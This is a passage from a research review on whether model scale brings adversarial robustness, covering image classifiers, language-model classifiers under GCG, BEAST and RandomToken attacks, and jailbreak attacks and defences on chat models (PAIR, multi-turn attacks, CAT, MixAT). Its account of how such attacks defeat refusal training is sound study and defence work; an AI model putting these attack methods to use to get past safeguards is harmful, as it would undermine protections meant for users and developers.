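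Because some of these human errors were ordinary mistakes, the team counted an attacked image as still valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the participants gave the same wrong label. One picture of a horse, for example, had come to look like a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

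These 727 images are therefore not adversarial examples, although the benchmark counts them as model failures. Excluding them raises the record model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. About a fifth of the remaining images still fool the model, so invalid images explain only some of its failures.

The match between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling is suggestive but weaker than it looks. The study had only three human participants, all on the research team. The ceiling is near 90% only for one formula and perfect training images. The human figure also depends on which model was attacked, because the attack was designed to fool that model. An attack aimed at people might lower their accuracy further.

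People and models could get the same overall score and still see images differently. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested this on larger photographs, using generated images that pairs of robust classifiers labelled differently. Seventeen robust classifiers that were not used to make the images agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between people.

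### What a pixel limit guarantees

At 8/255, both parts of the usual argument for a small pixel budget have problems. The argument is that people won't notice the change, so the correct label must stay the same. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested whether people could tell that an image had been altered. Participants almost always missed the smallest changes but noticed the larger ones fairly consistently.

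A viewer can notice speckles on a picture of a horse and still see a horse. But in the human study, some changes within the l-infinity limit altered what people thought the picture showed, which is a more serious problem for the limit than changes that are only noticeable.

Because the limit of 8/255 applies to each pixel separately, an attacker can lighten one edge, darken another and shift the colour of a whole patch. In an image only 32 pixels wide, these coordinated changes can weaken the features of one animal and add those of another.

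Training against attacks may make such images more common. An attack on an undefended model can exploit patterns that mean nothing to people, but when a model has learned to ignore those patterns, the attacker has to alter features that people use too. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made by attacking robust networks fooled people more easily than those made by attacking ordinary networks. If training does have this effect, the share of invalid images should grow as models improve, and a benchmark that keeps the original labels will increasingly understate their progress.

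*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases with a different kind of model. When a lecturer showed an audience some of the attacked images and a short list of possible labels, the audience chose the attacker's label. The demonstration was informal and used selected images, so it is evidence that the effect exists but doesn't show how common it is.

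Invalid images may also affect training. The team found one image of a horse that the weaker ten-step attack used in training had turned into something between a horse and a dog. The model would still be trained to classify it as a horse. The team didn't measure how often this happens, but such examples could contribute to the loss that scaling doesn't remove.

Small edits can change the right answer for images as well as text, but the problem is much less severe for images at this perturbation budget. About 93% of the test set either passed the team's validity rule or needed no check because the model had answered correctly.

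### An earlier study with a similar verdict

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) had already concluded that more compute alone would not solve adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10. They trained 320 models with the same pixel budget. Their WideResNets ranged from 36 million to 266 million parameters, and they also varied the training loss, number of attack steps, training length and whether the training data included 1 million synthetic images.

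They divided the runs into bands by training compute, took the most robust model in each and fitted a curve:

$$\text{robust accuracy (in \%)} = 50.86 \times \text{compute}^{\,0.01}$$

Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.02, so a model at 60% would rise only to about 61.4%. The curve accounted for 76% of the variation among the best models over a hundredfold range of compute.

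This improvement is much slower than in the later study, where a hundredfold increase in compute raised the worked example from 61.8% to 70.9%. The difference in data probably explains much of the gap. Debenedetti and colleagues had at most 1 million synthetic images, so they often used extra compute for larger models, more attack steps or repeated passes over the same images. Bartoldson and colleagues used theirs for new images as well as larger models. Models in the earlier study gained more from compute when they had synthetic data, which is consistent with this explanation.

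The formula for the earlier curve also has no upper limit. Extended far enough, the curve would pass 100%, so it describes the tested range and can't predict one.

Small details of the training also mattered. The researchers tried to reproduce a published model with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58%, but their version reached only 59.92%. That 3.7-point gap is larger than the gain their curve predicts from a tenfold increase in compute. They ran each configuration only once, so they couldn't give confidence intervals. Bhavya Kailkhura of Lawrence Livermore co-wrote both studies, so they are not fully independent.

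### The record since 2024

Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the RobustBench leaderboard. The model with 73.71% still ranked first in April 2026. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust models on this part of the leaderboard, none newer than 2024. The ten most robust had an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, about six points below the best ordinary classifier, so some of their remaining errors are on unattacked images.

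Some higher scores dropped under attacks designed for the specific defence. MeanSparse, which modifies the record model after training, scored 75.28% under standard AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the original model. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a defence that combines a model's internal signals at several image resolutions and reduced its robust accuracy from 62% to 11%.

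The highest published accuracy under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained model appears to be 74.97%, a result that is not on the leaderboard. It comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper in which Wu, Song and colleagues replaced the WideResNet with a vision transformer. This type of network divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. Their best model had 302 million parameters and reached 95.76% accuracy on clean images.

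The experiments partly separate the effect of model size from that of training time. Increasing the transformer from 85 million to 302 million parameters, with the same number of training passes, raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.17%. Training the smaller model three times as long instead raised it to 72.52%. The record came from training the larger model five times as long as in the first comparison.

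Later results roughly fit the predicted curve but hardly test it. The best result has risen by only 1.3 points since the scaling study and remains far below 84%. The formula predicts a gain of about 2.4 points from ten times the record WideResNet's compute, but nobody appears to have published a run that large. The curve predicts slow progress, but progress may also have been slow because few groups have been willing to pay for larger experiments.

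The transformer result suggests that the constants depend on the type of network. Wu and colleagues trained their model on about as many images, counting repeats, as were used for the record WideResNet. Their model was more robust despite having fewer parameters and lower-quality synthetic data, with only 50 million distinct generated images instead of 300 million. A ceiling fitted to WideResNets may therefore be too low for other networks, although the invalid images would still limit any model's score against the original labels.

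## ImageNet models with and without adversarial training

The CIFAR-10 scaling laws do not show whether larger image models are more robust without adversarial training. ImageNet allows a better comparison because researchers have run white-box attacks on both adversarially trained and ordinary models with up to about a billion parameters.

### Adversarial training with a billion parameters

Adversarial training takes even more compute on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because the images are larger. Until 2024, the largest adversarially trained ImageNet models had about 200 million parameters. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues trained one with about a billion. Their method, AdvXL, does most of the training on shrunken images under weak attacks.

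The models are vision transformers, which need less compute when an image has fewer patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, but the same image shrunk to 112 × 112 has only 49. The long first stage of training uses shrunken images and one or two PGD steps per image. A much shorter second stage uses full-size images and three steps.

The team measured the effect of each shortcut on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 87 million parameters and 16-pixel patches. Shrinking the images cut compute by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using one attack step instead of three in the first stage halved the compute and left robust accuracy unchanged. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

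Training the largest models took more images than anyone had labelled, so the team used captioned images from the web. A separate text model, kept fixed, converted each caption into an embedding. The team trained the image model to give each attacked image an embedding close to its own caption's and far from those of other captions.

The largest model, a ViT-g/14, was trained on 5.12 billion examples drawn from about 1.3 billion images, or about four examples per image. The later stages on larger images added less than 1% to the number of examples. Training it took about 12 times as much compute as training the previous best model. The team estimates that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much.

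This model reached 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 59.6% robust accuracy for the previous best. It was trained only against l-infinity attacks, but its robustness generalised to attacks with other limits. With an l2 budget of 2, its robust accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier l-infinity-trained model.

### Separating model size from data

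Wang and colleagues also varied model size, training images and length of training. The table gives their results against 20-step PGD at 4/255. The last column is calculated from the two accuracies.

| Model | Distinct images | Examples in first stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 1.3 million | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% | 28.1% |
| ViT-L | 1.3 million | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% | 26.9% |
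| ViT-H | 1.3 million | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% | 28.2% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% | 26.0% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% | 24.5% |
| ViT-H | 13 million | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% | 23.4% |
| ViT-L | 400 million | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% | 22.7% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% | 18.1% |

When models were trained on only the 1.3 million standard ImageNet images, increasing their size soon added little robustness. ViT-L has about 3.5 times as many parameters as ViT-B, and its robust accuracy was 2.2 points higher. ViT-H is about twice as large as ViT-L, but its robust accuracy was only another 0.2 points higher. Attacks succeeded about as often against ViT-H as against ViT-B, so ViT-H's higher robust accuracy came from making fewer mistakes on unattacked images.

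More varied data helped even without more training. Replacing the standard images with a set ten times as large raised ViT-L's robust accuracy by 1.4 points, and training about three times as long added another 2.2. With the larger dataset and longer training, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points instead of 0.2. That comparison is not perfectly controlled, because ViT-H also trained on smaller images and against a slightly stronger attack.

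The largest gain, 7.7 points, came when ViT-H's training set grew from 13 million images to 1.3 billion and the model processed 6.5 times as many examples during training. The kind of data also changed, from labelled photographs to captioned web images, so the gain can't be attributed to quantity alone. As on CIFAR-10, a larger model needed more data to benefit fully from its size.

Training methods can affect robustness more than model size or the amount of training data. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) raised the robust accuracy of a convolutional network with about 29 million parameters from 37.1% to 48.6% using the same training set. They started adversarial training from a normally trained classifier, used heavier data augmentation and trained for longer. With their best methods, a network about three times as large scored only 6.1 points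 higher, 56.3% against 50.2%. A size trend drawn from models in different papers could therefore mostly reflect differences in training.

### Ordinary models under white-box attack

Without adversarial training, image models have almost no robustness at the usual budgets. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of network designs and training methods, ran several attacks on each model. The table below gives its results for ViT-B/16. The three right-hand columns show the share of correctly classified images that survived every attack at the l-infinity budget in the column heading.

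| Training | Clean accuracy | 0.5/255 | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.7% | 22.3% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Same settings, adversarial at 16/255 | 70.0% | 51.7% | 22.3% | 7.6% |
| Ordinary, improved settings | 75.1% | 18.7% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| Improved settings, adversarial at 0.5/255 | 74.7% | 75.8% | 17.9% | 0.002% |

The ordinary models showed some robustness only at 0.5/255, half the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Better ordinary training raised clean accuracy by more than eight points but didn't make the model more robust. The last row shows that adversarial training also has to match the attack's budget, since training at 0.5/255 gave strong protection at that budget and almost none at 8/255.

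Tang and colleagues compared 49 network designs under closely matched ordinary training. In most families, larger models were more robust at the smallest budget, so size alone can have some effect. The trend was inconsistent among networks designed for phones and other small devices, and it reversed for EfficientNets. Tang and colleagues suspected that the reversal occurred because larger EfficientNets also take larger images, and an l-infinity attacker can change every additional pixel. Consistent with that, larger EfficientNets were more robust under PGD with l1 or l2 budgets, which limit the total change to the image.

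Later and much larger models fail in the same way. CLIP models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images and can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat". In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) attacked three sizes of CLIP image encoder, the part that turns a picture into an embedding. They used the two gradient attacks from AutoAttack, at 2/255.

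| CLIP image encoder | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 76.4% | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.2% | 0.0% | 48.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 41.8% |

The fine-tuning trained each encoder to keep the embedding of an attacked image close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. It made all three much more robust, but the largest model ended up the least robust of them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest this is because they trained it on smaller batches of images. The ordinary ViT-g/14, which has the same basic design as the largest AdvXL model, scored zero at half the budget at which the AdvXL model scored 71.0%. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also reports that an ordinary CLIP model has no robustness at 2/255 or 4/255.

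Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, found the same with DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels on 142 million selected images. A 50-step PGD attack at 3/255 reduced the smallest model's classification accuracy from 94.9% to zero. They also compared how well models with 21 million, 86 million and 300 million parameters could find other photographs of the same Oxford landmark. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking, the models scored 84.5, 88.2 and 88.9 on clean images, and all three scored 0.46 under PGD.

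Model size did matter once Belousov and colleagues added a defence. They reduced each colour channel of the input image to three levels and spread the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. Under their strongest attack, the three models then scored 72.0, 82.8 and 88.9. The larger models handled the coarser images better, which explains some of the difference. The attack also did not account for the defence, so all three scores may be too high.

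These zeros show that any benefit from size is far too small to protect an ordinary model at 2/255 or 3/255. They don't prove that size has no effect, because no trend can appear when an attack defeats every model completely.

### The size trend under milder changes

Zimmerli and colleagues reported a clear size trend among 36 image models, nearly all of them ordinary ones, but they measured something different. Their fitted line for the average attack success rate, in percent, is

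$$\text{attack success rate} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

The line predicts an attack success rate of 41.1% for a model with 30 million parameters, 27.7% for one with 300 million and 14.3% for one with 3 billion. Each doubling of the parameter count lowers the predicted rate by about 4 percentage points. The line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, so the trend must flatten before then. Individual models can also be far from the line, as with the largest DINOv2 model, which had a rate of 10.3%, about half the predicted 19.9%.

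Because model size and dataset size are correlated, the researchers also fitted the two together. In that fit, ten times the parameters still removes 12.5 points, but ten times the data removes only about 0.5. However, dataset size doesn't measure data quality. The largest DINOv2 model did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many images, and the researchers attribute this partly to DINOv2's carefully selected training set.

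The average behind the line covers six kinds of change:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two sets of geometric masks laid over the picture
- changes involving added objects
- common corruptions such as blur
- artistic versions of the objects, such as drawings

None of them uses a model's gradients to find a change that fools that particular model. Zimmerli and colleagues say future work should test whether the trends hold for gradient attacks.

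The results for DINOv2 suggest they don't. Its two largest versions had the lowest average attack success rates of the 36 models, but the second-largest is the 300-million-parameter model whose landmark score fell to 0.46 under PGD. Tang and colleagues had also found that first training ViT-B/16 on a larger set of images raised its score on common corruptions from 29.9 to 50.2 but lowered its worst-case robustness to adversarial attacks.

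Training also had a large effect on robustness to these milder changes. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, one of the smallest networks in their study, on images covered with geometric masks. The fine-tuned network came close to human accuracy on masked pictures, while the ordinary version did poorly on even the faintest masks. The improvement generalised to masks with new shapes but not new colours.

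### What the usual citations tested

Researchers often cite older studies for the claim that vision models become more robust with scale. Howe and colleagues, for example, cite Xie and Yuille for network depth, Huang and colleagues (2023) for width, and three other studies for the amount of unlabelled data. At least three of these five studies used adversarial training.

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, used adversarial training for all their robustness results. On ImageNet, making a 152-layer network deeper hardly improved its accuracy with ordinary training, but with adversarial training, robust accuracy kept rising up to 638 layers. Their attacks had a large perturbation budget of 16/255 but had to produce one randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. Robust accuracy also depended heavily on the training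 images, with the 152-layer network reaching 39.2% when trained only on attacked images and 20.9% when trained on a mixture of attacked and clean ones.

In the clearest test of extra data, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), the data made a model more robust only when the model also trained against attacks. Carmon and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, used it to label 500,000 additional images and then trained new models on the enlarged dataset of 550,000. With adversarial training, the new model reached 62.5% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 55.4% for an earlier model that had used a similar method without the extra images. With ordinary training on the same 550,000 images, robust accuracy was zero, although clean accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 89.7% for the adversarially trained model.

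*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) also combined unlabelled images with adversarial training, again on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so it supports the same limited claim that more data helps a model learn to resist attacks.

Howe and colleagues first compared language models of different sizes using classifiers without adversarial training. The closest match in vision is ordinary encoders, which all scored about zero under white-box attack at 2/255 or 3/255, regardless of size. The smooth improvement reported for vision comes mainly from adversarially trained models, so differences in training explain part of the apparent gap between images and text.

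## Language-model classifiers from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters

Howe and colleagues compared language-model classifiers ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, with and without adversarial training. The effect of size on robustness varied from task to task without adversarial training but was much more regular with it, at least for attacks resembling those used in training.

### Models, tasks and attacks

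The ten Pythia models were all trained on the same public dataset of about 300 billion tokens, so they differ in little except size. The team replaced each model's output layer with a classifier, leaving 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters per model. They also used versions of Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 comparison is less controlled because the developers did not release the training data, and the team estimates that the smallest version was trained on more text than the others.

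The team fine-tuned the models on 20,000 examples per task. The table gives each Pythia model's lowest accuracy across repeated runs, before any attack.

| Task | Question | 7.6 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Is this film review favourable? | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| PasswordMatch | Are these two passwords the same? | 99.5% | 99.5% |
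| WordLength | Which of these two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is less harmful? | 59.4% | 68.8% |

A seventh task, StrongREJECT, tests whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5 refuse harmful requests. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the replies.

The main attack was GCG, which searched for ten tokens to append to each text. The team also ran BEAST, which added 25 tokens, and a baseline called RandomToken, which drew ten random tokens repeatedly until the model failed or the attempts ran out. The added tokens should not change the right answer. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), the team's earlier account of the project, points out that a spam email with a few extra tokens is still spam. The PasswordMatch and WordLength prompts include an instruction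 to ignore anything after the second password or word.

Before any attack, the smallest Pythia model misclassified up to 13.9% of film reviews and the largest up to 4.5%. If those mistakes counted as successful attacks, the larger model would look more robust even under an attack that did nothing, so it is important to count only texts that a model classified correctly before the attack.

This rule works less well for Helpful and Harmless, the two hardest tasks. A classifier that could solve a fifth of the examples and picked labels at random for the rest would score 60%, and two thirds of its correct answers would be due to chance. Attacks can probably overturn such answers easily, so the attack success rate on these two tasks partly reflects how well a model can do the task.

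### Larger models without adversarial training

Ten iterations of the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model on nearly 100% of IMDB reviews and the largest on less than 20%. That is a drop of about 25 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, steeper than the 13 points Zimmerli and colleagues found for image models under a very different kind of attack.

On Spam, however, the attack succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On WordLength, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

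The rise on Spam occurred in the middle of the size range. Gleave (2024), a co-author of the study, discussed the project's earlier results in a talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, and said that attack success rates on a task like Spam had fallen from around 90% to 10% over the whole range. Gleave still called the overall pattern "a mess" and the benefit weak for a thousandfold increase in size.

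The shape of each curve is informative, but the success rates cannot be compared between tasks because the team adjusted the attack to avoid rates near 0% or 100%. They ran ten GCG iterations on Spam, IMDB and PasswordMatch and two on the other three tasks.

Robustness varied less with model size in Qwen2.5, partly because its range of sizes is narrower. Larger versions were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and there was no clear trend on Helpful. The team also suspects that small Qwen2.5 models gained robustness from their training data, much of which came from larger models.

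*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* also found that the effect of model size depends on the attack. The middle-sized of its three text-scoring models was generally the hardest to fool, but attacks that inserted whole sentences succeeded more often as size increased. The models were trained on 26 million human or machine preferences between texts and, as far as the researchers knew, had no adversarial training.

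On the refusal task, unlike the others, robustness improved with every increase in model size. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the chat models had received and the classifiers had not. They found that larger models learned more from each example in adversarial training, and they think the same happened when Qwen2.5's developers trained the models to refuse.

That explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by comparing the same chat models with and without safety training. Before the attack, the smallest model refused only 55.6% of requests, while the largest refused 98.1%, so many of the small model's refusals may have been borderline and easy to overturn, as with the classifiers that score near 60%.

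### More compute for the attacker

The effect of attack compute was much more regular than the effect of model size. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the compute used per input, the team's results roughly follow

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

The left side is the odds of success. The constant b sets the starting level, and a sets how quickly the odds rise with compute. With a = 1, doubling the compute doubles the odds, so a success rate of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) would rise to 18% (2 to 9) after one doubling and 31% (4 to 9) after two.

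A success rate measured after ten iterations would therefore rise with more iterations. The largest Pythia model's low rate on IMDB may mean that adversarial inputs are rare, or that GCG takes longer to find them. GCG consistently needed more iterations to reach the same success rate on larger Pythia models than on smaller ones, but needed similar numbers for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes.

The constant a also varied with model size, but not always in the same direction. For GCG attacks on Pythia, larger models generally had a smaller a on Spam, IMDB, Helpful and Harmless, so extra compute helped the attacker less. Size made almost no difference to a on PasswordMatch and WordLength. For BEAST attacks on Spam, larger models had a larger a in both families. Part of the noise in the size trends therefore comes from the choice of attack, as the search explanation predicts.

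### Adversarial training, round by round

In each round of adversarial training, the team added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool and then trained the model on 1,000 texts, some from the pool and some clean.

| Round | Attacked texts in the pool | Attacked texts in the mix | Clean texts in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| 3 | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| 4 | 800 | 800 | 200 |
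| 5 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 60 | 12,000 | 800 | 200 |

Once the pool held more than 800 texts, the team favoured recent texts and those on which the model had a high loss. They also lengthened the search as training went on, because after several rounds a model rarely failed under the original attack. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, which trained for eight rounds, each round's search was seven GCG iterations longer than the previous one.

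The largest Pythia models had five rounds of adversarial training and the smallest had 60, which kept total compute roughly similar. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or improved.

Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds, but the compute per round grows in proportion to model size. A model ten times as large would have to reach that level in a tenth of the rounds to use the same total compute, and the larger models needed more rounds than that.

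Larger models also started with an advantage on some tasks. When the team tested the models with 128 GCG iterations, twice the longest search in training, models of different sizes had improved at similar rates. The larger Pythia models kept their lead but did not extend it. Starting ahead may largely explain why they needed fewer examples.

### Attacks that differ from those in training

Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that also appends tokens. Training against the weaker RandomToken attack generalised less well to GCG, reducing its success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75% and helping large models less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learned a simple rule for spotting odd endings, which was of little use to the large models.

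The team then moved the ten tokens without retraining the models. On Spam, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness when the tokens came 90% of the way through the text, while small ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model resisted this attack on Spam, but not on the harder Harmless task.

Training against attacks that put tokens at the end of the text gave no reliable protection, at any model size, when the tokens came at the start. The team ran this test only once per model because each change to the start of a text requires reprocessing everything after it. Still, the failure across all sizes suggests that the models had partly learned to rely on the attack's position. PGD training changes every pixel of an image, so it offers image models no such shortcut.

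### The balance between attack and defence

Howe and colleagues also compared how much compute each side needs. They plotted the compute for adversarial training against the compute an attacker must use per input to reach a 2% success rate. Both scales are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means that

$$\text{attack compute} \propto (\text{training compute})^{s}$$

Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the attacker needs 100 units of compute per input to reach a 2% success rate. If the defender doubles the training compute, the attacker's requirement rises by a factor of √2, to about 141 units. An attacker who also doubles their compute has 200 units, so their success rate rises above 2%. If the defender used 100 times the training compute, the attacker would need only ten times as much compute per input.

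All the models had slopes below 1, so an attacker who increases compute by the same proportion as the defender gains an advantage. Gleave had earlier described a case in which doubling the defender's compute would also double the compute an attacker needs. The slope was even less favourable to the defender against attacks unlike those in training.

The argument that defenders will eventually gain the advantage rests on how the lines shift as models grow. The team divided both attack compute and adversarial training compute by the compute originally used to train each model. On this scale, the lines for larger models lie higher and further to the left, so attacking a larger model takes proportionally more compute even after proportionally less adversarial training. If the lines keep moving in that direction, attacking a single input will eventually take more compute than all of the adversarial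 training.

### Testing the extrapolation

On Spam, Howe and colleagues used roughly 0.01% to 1% of the original training compute for adversarial training, while attacks used between 0.000001% and 0.0001% of it per input.

For the largest models, counting GCG iterations gives a more direct comparison of training and attack compute. Five rounds of adversarial training include 1,000 searches averaging about 36 iterations each, or about 36,000 iterations in total. The tests used up to 128 iterations per input, so adversarial training took about 280 times as much compute as the longest attack on a single input.

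Across every model size and amount of training on Spam, the attack compute required, as a share of original training compute, varied by a factor of about 100. Attributing all of that variation to the 880-fold increase in size from the smallest model to the one with 6.7 billion parameters is generous to the defender. Even then, if the trend continued, a model would need about 27 trillion parameters to close that gap. If size accounted for only a tenfold increase, it would need about 100 quadrillion.

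These figures are too sensitive to serve as forecasts. They also assume that the attacker already needs all 128 iterations and never finds a better search method. Methods from Cardoso and colleagues and from Ben-Tov and Sharif already beat standard GCG on other tasks.

The study's other results give further reasons for doubt. If larger models merely keep their initial lead during adversarial training, the lines will continue to shift only if that lead grows with model size. Larger models had no such lead on WordLength, and the study's graphs of attack and defence compute cover only Spam, IMDB and Harmless.

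*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares attacks on Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. GCG's success per unit of compute was 19.7 times lower on the larger model, while that of another attack, JailBroken, was 2.6 times lower. The larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 14 times as much compute, which could explain most of GCG's drop. JailBroken's drop was smaller than this increase in compute, which suggests that the attack was more successful per pass on the larger model.

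Comparing the compute used for one attack with that used for all of adversarial training also leaves out the number of attacks. A developer trains the model once, while an attacker uses compute on every input. An attacker who wants to get one spam message through needs much less compute than the developer, but one who attacks thousands of messages separately may use more. Gleave also pointed out that larger models are harder to exploit but more valuable to exploit, and concluded that the balance changes little with size.

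### Training on attacked embeddings

Training with PGD on embeddings instead of a search over tokens would sharply reduce the defender's compute. Recent work, including *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), calls this method continuous adversarial training.

The main experiments concern chat models and harmful requests, which the models should refuse. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) used ten gradient steps to change each token's embedding, within a small l2 budget, so that a harmful reply became more likely. Their method, CAT, trains the model to refuse anyway. It also trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it remains useful.

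CAT used 20 passes through the model to create one attacked example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that trains against GCG. The researchers report that CAT needed at least 299 times less compute than R2D2 over a whole training run.

CAT's protection generalised to real text. In five models with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters, it considerably improved average robustness to three text attacks. But two of the five remained highly vulnerable to PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording the request. In a control experiment on the smallest model, the same kind of fine-tuning without attacks gave no improvement. The tests used only 40 requests, so one request changes a success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

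In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) also perturbed activations deeper inside the model, at four layers with a separate l2 budget for each, and trained the model to refuse despite the changes. On Llama3-8B, this reduced GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9%. Ordinary refusal training, with no attacks, had already reduced it to 3.9%, so most of the improvement did not depend on adversarial training. On an older 7-billion-parameter model, their method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 and did at least as well on all but one measure.

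These defences worked less well against other kinds of attack. In the talk *Powering Up Capability Evaluations*, one of the latent-training researchers said that outside testers had reliably defeated their released models in under a month by spreading requests over several turns of conversation.

*MixAT* (2025) measured the weakness by counting a request as a failure if any of several attacks succeeded, the same rule that AutoAttack uses for images. The MixAT method rewords a request, then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded version. In the table of results for Zephyr-7B, the first three columns of figures are attack success rates, and the last is the score on a test of whether the model still answers safe questions that resemble unsafe ones.

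| Training | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | Safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

Training on embeddings protected this model well against GCG, which changes tokens, but much less against rewording. All three defences also led the model to refuse more safe questions.

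The comparison between CAT and R2D2 is less certain. Xhonneux and colleagues had found the opposite ranking under PAIR, where the attack succeeded 10% of the time against CAT and 40% against R2D2 on the same base model. Results from a few dozen requests and an attack that depends on another language model are evidently hard to reproduce.

Theorists have begun to explain why perturbing embeddings during training helps. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer and derives a bound on its error under token attacks. The bound shrinks as the perturbation budget in training grows. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a related result by Fu and colleagues for training on added tokens, in which the length of attack a model can resist grows with the square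 of the length used in training. If training on 10 tokens protected against 100, training on 20 would protect against 400.

### Whether cheaper training changes the size trend

None of these results shows how the benefit of embedding attacks changes with model size. Xhonneux and colleagues used models from different families and gave the two smaller ones larger perturbation budgets than the rest, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effects of family and training. They lacked the compute to try models with 70 billion parameters. Sheshadri and colleagues trained two models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. *MixAT* includes models with up to 32 billion parameters, but only two of its four models, with 14 billion and 32 billion, belong to the same family.

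Howe and colleagues suggest that these methods could shift the balance towards the defender. In their five-round procedure, replacing each GCG search with ten PGD steps on embeddings would reduce the compute for adversarial training by a factor of about 100. The full procedure would then take less than three times the compute of one 128-iteration GCG attack, instead of about 280 times. The attacker could not replace GCG in the same way, because an email has to consist of real tokens.

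That calculation assumes that training on attacked embeddings protects a classifier as much as training on attacked text. The chat-model results suggest this may be roughly true for GCG, but Ebrahimi and colleagues found that noise in the embeddings protected their news classifier much less than real character changes did. Repeating the Pythia experiments with embedding attacks would test the assumption and show whether the saving grows or shrinks as models get larger.

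## When larger language models are easier to mislead

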